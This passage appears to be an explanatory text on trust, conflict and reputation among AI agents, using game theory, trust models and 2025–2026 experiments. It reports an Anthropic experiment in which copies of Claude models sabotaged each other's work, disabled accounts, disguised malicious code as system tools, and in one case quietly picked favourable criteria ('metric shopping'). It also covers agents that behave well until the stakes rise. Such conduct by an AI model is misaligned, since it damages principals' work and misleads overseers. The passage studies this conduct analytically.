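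The gap widens if the agent restores the file and it vanishes again. If each deletion is independent, the agent considering three explanations puts the probability of hostility at 22%, while the agent considering two puts it at 98%.

Whether the agent should lock the other one out also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If locking out a colleague would do as much harm as failing to lock out a saboteur, a lockout makes sense only when hostility is more likely than not. The agent with two explanations would then lock the other one out after the first deletion, but the agent with three would not. If failing to lock out a saboteur would do ten times as much harm, a lockout makes sense whenever the probability of hostility is above 1 in 11, or about 9%, so both agents would choose it. Often, a better choice than locking the other agent out or doing nothing is to restore the file from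 a backup, ask the other agent what it is doing, and wait.

Counting deletions is a poor way to tell whether the other agent is hostile, because deletions are assumed to be more likely under hostility. With these numbers, even the agent that considers three explanations would think hostility more likely than not after a fifth deletion. It would learn more from which files disappear. Suppose the missing file directly blocked the other agent's task. If such files make up nine in ten deletions by an agent with conflicting instructions, but only two in ten deletions by a saboteur or by accident, the probability of hostility after one deletion falls from 13% to about 3%. However, a clever saboteur could choose files that make it look like an agent with conflicting instructions.

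### Three agents and one backend

In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic put current models in very nearly this position. Each run used three copies of the same Claude model, working in one codebase but each on its own virtual machine. All three had to move the same backend (the part of an application that runs on a server) from Python to another language. Each copy had a different target language, and none of them knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic watched for four hours. It had built the test after noticing similar behaviour in real use.

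Every model that Anthropic tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. But all three agents had legitimate assignments that couldn't all succeed, an explanation that the agent described above left out when it considered only two. The agents began to protect their own work and sabotage the others', with increasingly aggressive malicious code. They shut down each other's programs and disabled each other's accounts. Some also disguised their code as a harmless system tool or as another agent's work, which must have made it even harder to tell who was doing what.

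The agents sometimes recognised that they might be going too far. One copy of Mythos Preview considered revoking the others' access, and noted that this was very aggressive and could harm real colleagues. It weighed this against the risk of an endless fight that would leave the backend unusable for everybody.

Anthropic ran each model 120 times and classified the runs by outcome. A run ended by *force* if one agent locked the others out, by *passivity* if all but one agent gave up, and by *truce* if all three agreed on a way out. The remaining runs never settled. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

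That last figure measures only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force before undoing the lockout and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic observes that the Mythos models were often good at locking others out before they settled the conflict constructively, and concludes that an agent's skill at carrying out tasks is separate from its willingness to get along with others. If a company were using the backend at the time, an hour of sabotage might still be expensive even if it ended in a truce.

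The truces usually came after an agent realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. The agents left apologies in text files or in the notes attached to their code changes, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. A copy of Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly itself. Anthropic attributes the worst escalation, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to a repeated failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

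In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a tournament. They built the application in each language, compared performance, and let the winner have the codebase. In one case, the agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught "metric shopping". The agents working in Go and TypeScript lost, conceded gracefully and gave up the jobs their users had given them, which those users may or may not have wanted.

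These results call for caution for several reasons. All three agents in a run were copies of one model, and Anthropic's other experiments show that copies tend to act alike. If one copy is inclined to propose a truce, the other two are probably inclined to accept it, but agents from different developers may not be. The agents also had enough control over the shared machine to lock each other out, which a careful company might not allow. And because every agent had an honest assignment, a model that offered a truce to everybody would have done very well, so the experiment can't show how Mythos 5 would treat a real saboteur.

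### How retaliation locks in

Even agents that are willing to cooperate can end up in a long feud. *Tit for tat* is a well-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which an agent cooperates in the first round, then copies whatever the other agent did last. Two agents that play it get 3 points each per round, as long as neither makes a mistake.

Suppose that agent A once approves a change from B without reading it, through some glitch. B retaliates in the next round. But in that round A is copying B's earlier cooperation, so A cooperates while B defects. Then A retaliates while B cooperates, and so on. They take turns at exploiting each other and average 2.5 points a round. The next mistake has an even chance of ending the feud or of turning it into mutual defection, which pays 1 point each and lasts until somebody makes yet another mistake. Over a long game, the two spend a quarter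 of the rounds cooperating, half of them taking turns and a quarter in mutual defection:

$$\tfrac14\times 3+\tfrac12\times 2.5+\tfrac14\times 1=2.25$$

If the game is long enough, making fewer mistakes doesn't raise this average, because mistakes end feuds as well as start them.

A little forgiveness solves the problem. Suppose each agent responds to a defection by cooperating anyway with probability g. Each round of a feud then has a chance g of being the last. If g is one in three, a mistake leads to two further one-sided rounds on average. If each agent also makes a mistake in 1% of its moves, both average about 2.97 points.

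More forgiveness than that would invite exploitation. An agent that defects once against a cooperating partner gains 2 points, because it gets 5 instead of 3. If it goes back to cooperating in the next round, the partner retaliates with probability 1 − g, and the agent then gets 0 instead of 3. The defection doesn't pay as long as the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

$$3(1-g)\ge 2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad g\le\tfrac13$$

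An agent that always defects would average 1 + 4g points, which exceeds 3 only if g is above one half, so one in three is the stricter limit. Both limits depend on the payoffs. If exploiting a partner earned 5.5 points instead of 5, an agent could forgive only one defection in six.

Forgiving also lowers an agent's score against a partner that really does defect every time. Strict tit for tat earns 1 point a round against such a partner, while an agent that forgives one time in three earns only 0.67. That loss is about half of the roughly 0.7 points a round that forgiveness gains with a partner that plays tit for tat. At these payoffs, forgiving is the better policy unless more than about two-thirds of partners are unconditional defectors. An agent that puts the probability of hostility at 13% should therefore forgive, and one that puts it at 98% should not, so leaving out an explanation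 can both start a feud and prolong it.

But forgiveness repairs only occasional mistakes. In Anthropic's experiment, the agents repeatedly damaged each other's work because each had to do so to finish its own job. An agent that forgave one overwritten file in three would still have been in a conflict four hours later. Ending that kind of conflict took communication, and often a request for new instructions. The calculation also assumes that an agent can lose only a few points in a round and can win them back later. If the other agent can delete the only copy of a database or lock its rival out for good, there may be no later rounds in which forgiveness could help.

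### Agents that nobody has observed

The opposite of forgiveness is to strike first. The most extreme case for doing so is the "Dark Forest" argument, named after a 2008 novel by Liu Cixin, which holds that a civilisation should immediately attack any other it detects. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) analyses the general version of this choice, in which an agent that has located another nearby can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. The paper mentions open networks of autonomous agents as one place where this choice arises. Ten of the 16 earlier treatments that Dam examined assume that the agent knows everybody who is involved, whereas Dam assumes that it can never be sure of this.

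An agent that nobody has noticed may be watching, and may react differently to each choice. It might help an agent that holds back and attack one that strikes, or the other way round. Dam asks how likely the agent can consider such an intervention before the choice that looks best without it stops being reliable. The answer is a threshold:

$$w\le\frac{m}{m+a(n-1)}$$

Here w is the probability that an unobserved agent intervenes, and m is the extra survival time that the favoured choice offers if none does. a is the chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks, and n is the number of steps after the first. Hidden helpers and attackers could shift the comparison toward the other choice by at most a(n − 1). Dam proves that m is always smaller than a(n − 1), so the threshold is always below one half.

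In Dam's main example, the located agent is a known aggressor that will attack in every later step, with a 99% success rate. The agent deciding whether to strike survives a quiet step with probability 0.9, and its strike succeeds with probability 0.9. Over two later steps, striking gives an expected 2.63 steps of survival and doing nothing gives 1.91, so m is about 0.72 and the threshold is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.9), or about 0.445. Striking is the better choice if the agent thinks the probability of an intervention is below that threshold. The threshold falls to 0.398 over six later steps and to 0.039 over 200. Over a long period, the case for striking even a proven attacker therefore becomes weak unless the agent assumes something about which other agents are present.

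This means that, above the threshold, at least *some* belief about the unobserved agents, however odd, would favour a choice other than striking. Striking isn't necessarily wrong in that case. Dam explicitly recommends no course, and the result applies equally to arguments for restraint. In one of Dam's constructions, a strike even protects the agent that makes it. The strike reveals the agent to a weak attacker, which gets to it first, and a strong attacker then looks for another target because this one may already be gone. In the worked case, the agent can expect to last 4.87 steps out of seven if it strikes and 1.97 if it does nothing, although its strike threatens neither attacker.

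The thresholds depend heavily on the assumption that hidden agents may help as well as harm. If the agent can rule out help and knows the located agent completely, the threshold for striking the aggressor over 200 steps rises from 0.039 to 0.474, though it can never reach one half. The threshold for collaborating over 60 steps with a partner that returns collaboration and otherwise does nothing rises from 0.459 to 0.85. So when hidden agents can only do harm, working with a reliable partner can be justified under much more uncertainty about them than striking first can. The threshold for striking the aggressor over six steps also rises, from 0.398 to 0.768, if no hidden agent is close enough to respond for five steps.

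Dam makes an exception for an agent that knows every course but one would destroy it. That agent can safely take the remaining course. The model also assumes an agent wants only to survive for as long as possible. But a coding agent should care more about its principal's backend than about its own account, and it can ask a human for help, unlike a civilisation in a dark forest.

How far the result applies to software agents depends mostly on whether they can know who else is present. In a company's repository, an administrator can list every account with access and check the logs. An agent there can come close to the situation that the ten earlier treatments assume, where it can decide based on what it knows about the other agent alone. No such list exists on the open internet, and an agent that retaliates against one stranger may be doing so in front of others.

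## Defining trust and calculating it from a record

An agent that wants to hand over part of its work has to predict which other agents will do it properly, based on what it knows about them. Researchers have disagreed about whether trust is just that prediction or also includes the reasons behind it.

### An expectation or a set of beliefs

Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, wanted to give software agents a trust value they could calculate. In his model, an agent has a basic disposition to trust, a general trust in each agent it knows, and a situational trust in that agent for a particular matter. For example, Marsh would trust his brother to drive him to the airport, but not to fly the plane. The values run from −1 (complete distrust) to just under +1. Marsh excludes +1 because an agent with absolute trust in another would stop considering evidence about it.

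Situational trust in agent y for situation α is a product of three numbers, and the agent cooperates if the product is above a threshold:

$$T(y,\alpha)=U(\alpha)\,I(\alpha)\,\hat T(y)\qquad \text{threshold}=\frac{\text{risk}}{\text{competence}+\hat T(y)}\,I(\alpha)$$

Here U is the situation's utility to the agent, I is its importance, and T̂ is an estimate of general trust from experience with y in similar situations. Suppose the furniture maker's agent is dealing with the rival's agent that has honoured all twenty of its lorry bookings, and sets general trust and competence at 0.9, risk at 0.3, utility at 0.8 and importance at 0.9. Situational trust is then 0.65, above the threshold of 0.15, so it books the lorry. The calculation doesn't include the rival's opposed interests. They could lower general trust, but that value comes from past dealings, which have gone well.

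The formula breaks down if the dealings have gone badly. If general trust is −0.95 and everything else is the same, situational trust is −0.68. But competence and trust now add up to −0.05, which makes the threshold −5.4. Since −0.68 is higher than −5.4, the agent cooperates with a capable rival that it distrusts almost completely. Marsh acknowledges that the threshold is nonsensical for some negative values and suggests that it may be better to leave trust out of the calculation. The threshold would then be 0.3, and the agent would refuse.

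Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, object to reducing trust to a probability. In their account, an agent trusts another for a task if it has a goal that the task serves, believes the other is able and willing to do the task, and is ready to accept the risk of relying on it. They still calculate a degree of trust, by multiplying the agent's separate levels of confidence that the other has the opportunity to do the task, is able to do it, intends to do it, and will persist. Hübner, Ben-Naim and colleagues later developed a version of this account in formal logic, arguing that a numerical value loses important properties of trust.

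These illustrative figures compare the rival's agent, this time without a contract, with the friendly agent of the sister company that sends lorries to the wrong depot:

| | Opportunity | Ability | Intention | Persistence | Degree of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's agent | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Sister company's agent | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.41 |

Both agents are trusted to the same degree, but they need different remedies. A fine for lateness might raise the rival's intention to 0.95 and the degree of trust in it to 0.77. It would do little for the sister company's agent, which already intends to deliver and needs a better way to check addresses. On this account, a capable agent with opposed interests can be trustworthy for a task if something such as a contract gives it a reason to do the task. A later text by Castelfranchi and Falcone, which InterPARES Trust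 quotes, describes a stronger form of trust, the belief that the other is benevolent or intends to adopt one's interests. The rival would not earn this kind of trust just by delivering on time.

Multiplying the four numbers assumes that they are independent and makes trust always increase with ability. But a skilled saboteur can do more damage than a clumsy one. The product does not account for this, so the decision has to include the larger possible loss separately.

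Intention is the hardest of the four to estimate for a learned agent, because an observer must infer it from the agent's instructions, its principal's incentives and its conduct. *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the internal representation of trust in GPT-J-6B, an old open language model, aligned most closely with Castelfranchi and Falcone's account, followed by Marsh's. This doesn't show which beliefs an agent would act on.

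### When to rely on another agent

Let p be the probability that the other agent behaves well, G what the principal gains if it does, and L what the principal loses if it doesn't, both compared with not relying on it. Relying on the agent is worthwhile if the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

$$pG>(1-p)L,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p>\frac{L}{G+L}$$

Suppose the furniture maker has two loads to send, spare packaging and a stand for a trade fair, and p is 0.75 for both. Hardly anybody will mind if the packaging arrives late, but if the stand does, the firm will miss the fair.

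| Load | Gain | Loss | Threshold for p | Expected result at p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare packaging | €40 | €10 | 0.20 | +€27.50 |
| Trade-fair stand | €100 | €1,900 | 0.95 | −€400 |

The agent should entrust the carrier with the packaging but not with the stand.

Castelfranchi and Falcone describe the same comparison in words, and note that a full calculation would include alternatives, such as other carriers. They also allow for a limit on acceptable damage. If the possible damage exceeds that limit, the agent refuses, whatever the odds or possible gain. Such a limit makes sense for a loss that would bankrupt the firm, because no later deals could make up for it.

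The rule also clears up a difficulty in Marsh's model. Marsh noticed that an important task can call for a higher threshold, because it has to be done well, or for a lower one, because it has to be done at all. In the rule, the need for the task raises G, and the harm from a failure raises L. If G and L both double, the threshold stays the same.

G and L should be the principal's gain and loss, but a learned agent may use different values. If training rewarded an agent for completing jobs and hardly penalised it for what happened afterwards, it might put the loss on the trade-fair stand at only €100, which would lower the threshold to 0.5. It would then hand over the stand at p = 0.75 and cost its principal an average of €400, even though its estimate of the carrier was right.

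### The beta reputation score

The rule needs a value for p. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, calculate one from r good and s bad dealings. They assume that each dealing goes well with some fixed probability θ, which the observer doesn't know. Before seeing any evidence, the observer considers every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. A given value would produce the record with a probability proportional to θ multiplied by itself r times and 1 − θ multiplied by itself s times. By Bayes' rule, this product is also the weight that each value of θ deserves after the evidence. The chance that the next dealing goes well is the weighted average of θ:

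$$p=\frac{\int_0^1 \theta\cdot\theta^{r}(1-\theta)^{s}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{r}(1-\theta)^{s}\,d\theta}=\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

The last step uses the standard result that the integral of θᵃ(1 − θ)ᵇ from 0 to 1 is a! b!/(a + b + 1)!. The weights form a beta distribution, which gives the score its name.

For 8 good dealings and 2 bad ones, the score is 9/12, or 0.75. This is lower than the 80% success rate because the formula in effect adds one imaginary good dealing and one imaginary bad one to the record. These additions matter most when the record is short, so a single good dealing gives a score of 0.67 rather than 1.

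The rival's twenty honoured bookings give it a score of 21/22, or 0.955, which is just enough for the trade-fair stand. The sister company's agent failed in three of its last five jobs and scores 0.43 on them, but it could still carry the packaging. High thresholds take a long time to reach, because a carrier needs 19 dealings without a failure to score above 0.95 and 99 to score above 0.99.

The counts need not be whole numbers. If a delivery arrives on time but damaged, the observer can add 0.5 to each count.

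### Separating distrust from ignorance

Like a single number for attitude, the beta score can't always tell a stranger from an agent with a long record, since both can score 0.5. Marsh's scale has the same problem at zero, but he also records whether one agent knows another. Subjective logic, a method that Jøsang developed for reasoning with incomplete evidence, instead divides the observer's opinion into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u:

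$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2}\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2}\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

The three parts always add up to 1, and the beta score equals b + u/2.

| Record | Score | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 good, 2 bad | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| No dealings | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 good, 10 bad | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 1 bad | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 6 good, 13 bad | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.10 |

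The agents in the last two rows have the same score, but the observer has good reason to distrust only the one with 13 failures, because the other's score may just be due to chance.

This difference affects whether an agent is worth trying out. Suppose a regular job brings a gain of €40 or a loss of €60, which puts the threshold at 0.6. A stranger and an agent with 10 good and 10 bad dealings both score 0.5, so hiring either once loses €10 on average. But if the stranger does well, its score rises to 0.67, and each later job is worth an expected €6.67. The stranger has an even chance of doing well, so the trial pays for itself on average if the principal has more than three later jobs to offer. The agent with the mixed record would need six successes in a row to rise above the threshold.

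Uncertainty in this sense depends only on how many dealings the observer has counted, so it can be very low even if all of them were small jobs and the next one is large. Jøsang and Ismail also give rules for combining opinions from third parties, which raise other problems.

### Forgetting old evidence

An agent's conduct can change, so old dealings may deserve less weight. Marsh gives his agents a limited memory span, but the estimate can then jump when one very good or very bad dealing drops out of memory. In Jøsang and Ismail's smoother method, the observer multiplies both counts by a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1 before adding each new dealing. If λ is 0.5, the latest dealing has full weight, the one before it half, and the one before that a quarter.

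*An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) gives the example of an agent with five good dealings followed by a bad one. If all dealings count equally, the bad one lowers the agent's score from 0.86 to 0.75. If each new dealing halves the weight of earlier ones (λ = 0.5), the bad one lowers the score from 0.75 to just under 0.5.

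Forgetting also limits how much trust an agent can earn, because the two counts can't add up to more than 1/(1 − λ). If λ is 0.9, the observer never has more than ten dealings' worth of evidence. Even a perfect record then can't get a score above 11/12, or about 0.92, which is too low for any carrier to qualify for the trade-fair stand. To make a score of 0.95 possible, λ would have to be above 0.944, and a dealing would then take about twelve more dealings to lose half its weight. ElSalamouny and colleagues found no sound guidance in the literature on choosing λ. Algamdi, Coenen and Lisitsa, in *Reputation System Aggregation and Ageing Factor Selection using Subjective Opinions Classification*, propose choosing it adaptively.

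A different approach is to model the changes themselves. ElSalamouny and colleagues favour hidden Markov models, in which an agent switches between states that the observer can't see, each with its own chance of good conduct. Suppose an agent behaves well 95% of the time in its reliable state and 5% of the time in its unreliable state. After twenty good dealings, the observer is 99% sure that the agent is in the reliable state. Then two dealings in a row go badly. If we ignore the small chance of further switches, these are the estimates that the next dealing will go well:

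| Method | Chance that the next dealing goes well |
|---|---|
| Beta score without forgetting | 0.88 |
| Beta score with λ = 0.9 | 0.74 |
| Hidden states | 0.24 |

The hidden-state model reacts much faster because it allows for sudden changes. But the observer has to estimate how many states there are, how the agent behaves in each and how often it switches, which takes far more data than counting good and bad dealings. An agent may also change in a way that fits none of the states.

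### Agents that behave well until the stakes rise

The beta model assumes that behaviour is fixed, which ElSalamouny and colleagues call a serious limitation. This assumption can be especially harmful when an agent's conduct depends on what is at stake. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by rating each other favourably and making honest sales. The buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through.

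Forgetting older dealings wouldn't have helped, since the most recent ones were good too. A hidden-state model that assumes agents switch at random wouldn't have helped either, because these sellers waited for a valuable sale before cheating. A learned agent can show the same pattern without planning to cheat, because a large job may differ from the small ones it has done well, and the difference may expose a flaw from its training.

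As one remedy, Jøsang and Ismail suggest weighting each dealing by its value. If a dealing counts as 1 for every €100 at stake, twenty faultless €10 jobs count as only two, and the score falls from 0.955 to 0.75. This makes a record of small jobs less useful to a fraud, but it also hurts honest small carriers. A carrier would need more than 180 faultless €10 jobs before it could take the trade-fair stand. An agent that is paid for its honest work can also still build up a valuable record at no cost and then cheat on something larger.

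Separate records for small and large jobs would keep the good small jobs from counting towards large ones at all. But large jobs are rarer, so the agent would have the least evidence for its most important decisions.

A deposit lowers the loss instead. Suppose the carrier hands over €1,850, which the furniture maker receives if the stand is late. The possible loss falls from €1,900 to €50, and the threshold from 0.95 to 0.33. However, the carrier has to tie up its money, and someone both sides trust has to hold it and settle disputes about whether the stand was late.

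### Replaced models and new names

An agent can keep its name and record after a developer updates its model or an operator rewrites its prompt. An observer who relies on that record would then be using one system's conduct to predict another's. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's terms, the observer's belief in persistence would be wrong even if the old agent's intentions had been good.

Forgetting corrects the score only after the new version has started to fail. A quicker fix is to tie the record to a version of the model, prompt and tools, and to reduce the counts when any of them changes. If an observer keeps 30% of the evidence after an update, the rival's twenty good bookings count as six. Its score falls from 0.955 to 0.875, which is again too low for the trade-fair stand. An agent with monthly updates might never build up a long record. The operator also has to disclose every change,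 although it may want to keep its prompt secret, and somebody has to verify the disclosures. Observers could instead test each new version before relying on it, but the tests take time and may not resemble the real job.

The opposite problem arises when the same system takes a new name. An agent with eight bad dealings and no good ones has a beta score of 0.1, while a newcomer has 0.5. An agent can therefore raise its score by taking a new identity whenever its bad dealings outnumber its good ones. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) use beta scores with forgetting for language-model agents in negotiations, but every party in their experiments keeps its identity from one game to the next, a condition that an open marketplace would have to enforce.

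A marketplace could discourage agents from taking new names by giving newcomers a low starting score. If each newcomer starts with one imaginary good dealing and nine imaginary bad ones, its score is 0.1, and an agent gains little by starting again. But an honest newcomer would then need 26 faultless dealings to reach 0.75, instead of 2. An entry fee can also work if it is higher than what an agent can gain by cheating once under each name, but it would also keep out honest agents that expect to do only a few small deals.

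Verified identities preserve the record by linking every agent to a person or a registered company. Checking identities costs money, and principals lose some privacy. Verification shows who is responsible for an agent but not how well the agent works, so it helps most where the victim can make a claim against the agent's principal.

An institution can also vouch for an agent that nobody knows. Marsh's example is a furniture remover who belongs to a professional body with rules of conduct, so a customer can judge the institution instead of the remover. The customer then has to trust the institution to enforce its rules, and the institution needs a way to inspect and punish its members.

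### Copies that fail together

The beta model assumes that, once θ is fixed, the outcome of one dealing does not affect the next. This assumption may not hold for copies of one model, because they share the same flaws and may all fail at once, much as Anthropic's agents all defected together in its repeated game.

Suppose three agents check a change to some code, and each misses a dangerous fault 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the fault in one case in a thousand. But if the agents are copies that always make the same mistakes, all three miss it in one case in ten. Multiplying the copies' failure rates would therefore underestimate the risk a hundredfold, even though each rate is accurate.

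Shared flaws also make a long record less informative. Suppose twenty copies have each done one similar job well, and the correlation between any two outcomes is ρ. A common statistical correction replaces the number of dealings n with a smaller effective number:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If ρ is 0.5, the twenty successes count as about 1.9 independent ones, and the score falls from 0.955 to about 0.74. The correction is approximate, and an observer would have to estimate ρ from occasions when several copies faced similar tasks.

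Because copies of a model are similar, an observer that sees one copy fail can be more careful with the others, including copies it has never met. A marketplace could therefore keep a record for each model as well as for each agent. Operators would have to reveal which model they use, and a careful operator's agent might lose business because another operator using the same model wrote a bad prompt.

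A firm can reduce the risk of its agents failing together by using models from different developers, but it then has to test and maintain several systems, some of which may be worse at the job. The models can also share training data and therefore make some of the same mistakes. Their separate reputation scores don't show how often they fail together, so the firm would have to give them the same tasks and count their shared failures.

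## What experiments show about trust between language-model agents

A reputation score is useful only if an agent judges each interaction correctly and then uses the score in its decisions. A language model has to work out from a transcript what counts as a good interaction, and it can judge another agent correctly but ignore that judgment when it acts. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have tested these steps separately, mostly in small artificial tasks.

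### Can agents tell who deserves trust?

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, gave a model a hard question, answers from other agents (its peers), and a record of the peers' answers to earlier questions. The first tests used two peers, one always right and one always wrong. The researchers trained two small models by reinforcement learning, and in most cases their accuracy rose. To test whether the models had learned which peer to trust, they swapped the peers' roles, so that the one with the perfect record was now wrong. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse. But when the models could read the peers' reasoning, their accuracy changed by only −5.4 to +2.7 points. They evaluated the current answers and made little use of the record. When both peers were wrong, accuracy fell from around 85% to between 20% and 49%.

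To address this, Zhou and colleagues split the task into two steps. The model first receives only the record and writes a profile of each peer. It then receives the profiles, the new question and the peers' answers, but not the record. A persuasive answer can't distort the profiles because the model writes them before receiving the answers.

The main tests used four peers and five earlier rounds. The most capable models named the most reliable peer more than 85% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Small versions of the Qwen 3 model learned this skill gradually through further training. In a hostile version of the test, one peer always argued for the right answer and the other three gave reasoning with planted errors. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash scored 85.6% alone, 84.4% with the peers' answers, and 97.8% when it also wrote profiles.

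Other gains were smaller, and the test sets were small, with 90 questions from MMLU-Pro and 40 from GPQA, a collection of difficult science questions. Profiles lowered Gemini 3 Flash's GPQA score from 92.5% to 85% in the version without planted errors, a difference of only three questions. Newer versions have since replaced all the leading models in the study.

Relying on a record also makes an agent easier to deceive. When the researchers swapped the peers' roles again, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy with profiles fell by more than 40%. A peer can exploit this reliance by behaving well until the stakes rise, as the sellers of the fake painting did.

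A saboteur with a plausible cover story should be harder to spot than a peer that keeps giving wrong answers. Sarker and colleagues set up negotiations among five agents representing organisations such as a company, a couriers' guild and a safety regulator. The agents played 20 games in a row. Each game concerned a new project with five issues to settle, and a deal needed four of the five votes. Four agents aimed for a deal, though some held out for better terms. The fifth secretly aimed to make the talks fail. After each game, every agent read the public transcript and gave each of the others a trust score between 0 and 1. It could carry only these scores into the next game.

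By the fifth game in the setting with two hard bargainers, the honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments, compared with 25% expected by chance. The main results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, which their developers have since replaced with newer models. The best scoring method depended on the model. Across all games, Gemini detected the saboteur about 98% of the time when it chose its own criteria, but only about 75% with a fixed list of five measures, such as how often a party's rejection was decisive. Grok did better with the fixed list (over 95%) than with its own criteria (75% to 89%).

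The researchers also adapted the beta reputation score. The model only counts good and bad events, such as a kept commitment or an unexplained reversal, and ordinary code calculates the score. Each game adds one unit of evidence, however many events the model reports. For example, three good events and one bad one in one game add 0.75 to the good count and 0.25 to the bad, which raises a stranger's score from 0.5 to 1.75/3, or 0.58. Older evidence loses a tenth of its weight with every game. This method detected the saboteur in 89.5% to 95.4% of assessments. It came second for both models, but it was the only method that stayed above 89% in every condition.

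However, the saboteur's beta score ended up between 0.42 and 0.51, close to the 0.5 of an agent with no record. The saboteur stood out only because the honest agents scored 0.75 to 0.80. The agents reported far less evidence against the saboteur than in favour of the others, partly because the instructions didn't count a rejection by itself as a bad event. When the models chose their own criteria, they gave obstruction at most 3.3% of the weight.

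With the fixed list, Gemini made a different mistake by taking conflicts of interest for hostility. Most of its votes on proposals from agents it distrusted were on proposals from honest agents that bargained hard. The coding agents made a similar mistake when they mistook one another for saboteurs.

### Do agents act on what they know?

Every game had at least one deal that all four honest agents could accept, and together they had enough votes to pass it. Yet when Sarker and colleagues gave the agents trust scores without saying how to use them, the scores didn't significantly raise the share of games that ended in a deal.

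The researchers call this shortfall the trust-agreement gap. It is the difference between how often agents reach a deal and how often they could with the same trust scores and the best possible instructions. Nobody can test every instruction, but any instruction that improves the result shows that the gap is at least that large. The researchers therefore took the scores that Grok's agents had formed without instructions, and replayed the games with guidance on how to use them. These are the rates of agreement with one hard bargainer:

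| What Grok's agents received | Beta score | Fixed list | Own criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores alone | 35.5% | 37.0% | 45.0% |
| The same scores, with instructions | 66.0% | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| Smallest possible gap, in points | 30.5 | 28.0 | 16.5 |

All three differences are statistically significant. But agents without scores agreed in 45.5% of games, so about a third of the gain in the first column only makes up for the drop when agents had scores alone. The instructions may also have helped by themselves, since agents given them with random scores agreed in 55.5% of games, although that increase could be due to chance. With two hard bargainers, the gap was only 3.5 to 8 points and could be zero. Instructions made no significant difference for Gemini. The evidence for a large gap is therefore strong for only one model in one setting.

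Many of the failures follow from the voting rule. A deal can pass with one rejection but not two, so when the saboteur votes no, one more no defeats it. In the setting with two hard bargainers, around 90% of the failed games between Gemini agents with trust scores included an honest proposal that would have satisfied every honest agent but failed because one hard bargainer and the saboteur rejected it. The hard bargainer usually knew who the saboteur was, but only 0.8% of cases included private reasoning that the saboteur's rejection made its own vote decisive. A better trust score would not have helped, because the agent had failed to work out what the score meant for its vote. Its principal got no deal, which was worth less than the deal the agent rejected.

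Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested more directly how models turn judgments into decisions. They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with unreliable partners and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, test a partner or pay for a backup. The prompt states how likely the partners are to fail and what everything costs, so the researchers could calculate which action had the lowest expected cost over the rest of the scenario. In 15 scenarios, the best first action cost slightly more at first but gave the model useful information about its partner.

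| Model | Best action chosen | All three decisions right | Chose to learn, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% | 12 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% | 1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% | 0 |

A common error was buying tests that were not worth their price. A test is worth buying only if one of its possible results would change what the agent does next. For example, any carrier with a score above 0.20 could take the furniture maker's load of spare packaging. A carrier with eight good dealings and two bad ones scores 0.75. If it failed a trial delivery, its score would still be 0.69, so the agent would hire it anyway and the trial would waste money. In 32 of Chu and Huang's scenarios no test was worth its price,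 but Sonnet 5 bought one in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. The seven models together bought 108 such tests, 61 of which would have been useless even if they had been free. The opposite error also occurred, with Haiku 4.5 skipping 8 of 42 tests that were worth buying.

Some models also missed chances to learn about their partners from ordinary work. In one scenario, two advisers each recommend a route. Reserving both routes has an immediate expected cost of 1.837, compared with 1.860 for following one adviser. But an agent that reserves both learns only whether at least one route worked, while an agent that follows one adviser learns whether that adviser was right. That knowledge lowers the expected total cost of the scenario's three decisions from 9.282 to 8.681. Sonnet 5 chose the lower immediate cost in 14 of 15 such scenarios. Yet in seven comparable scenarios where the information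 was available from a separate audit, it bought the audit every time. How often a model checks its partners is therefore a poor measure of how well it learns about them.

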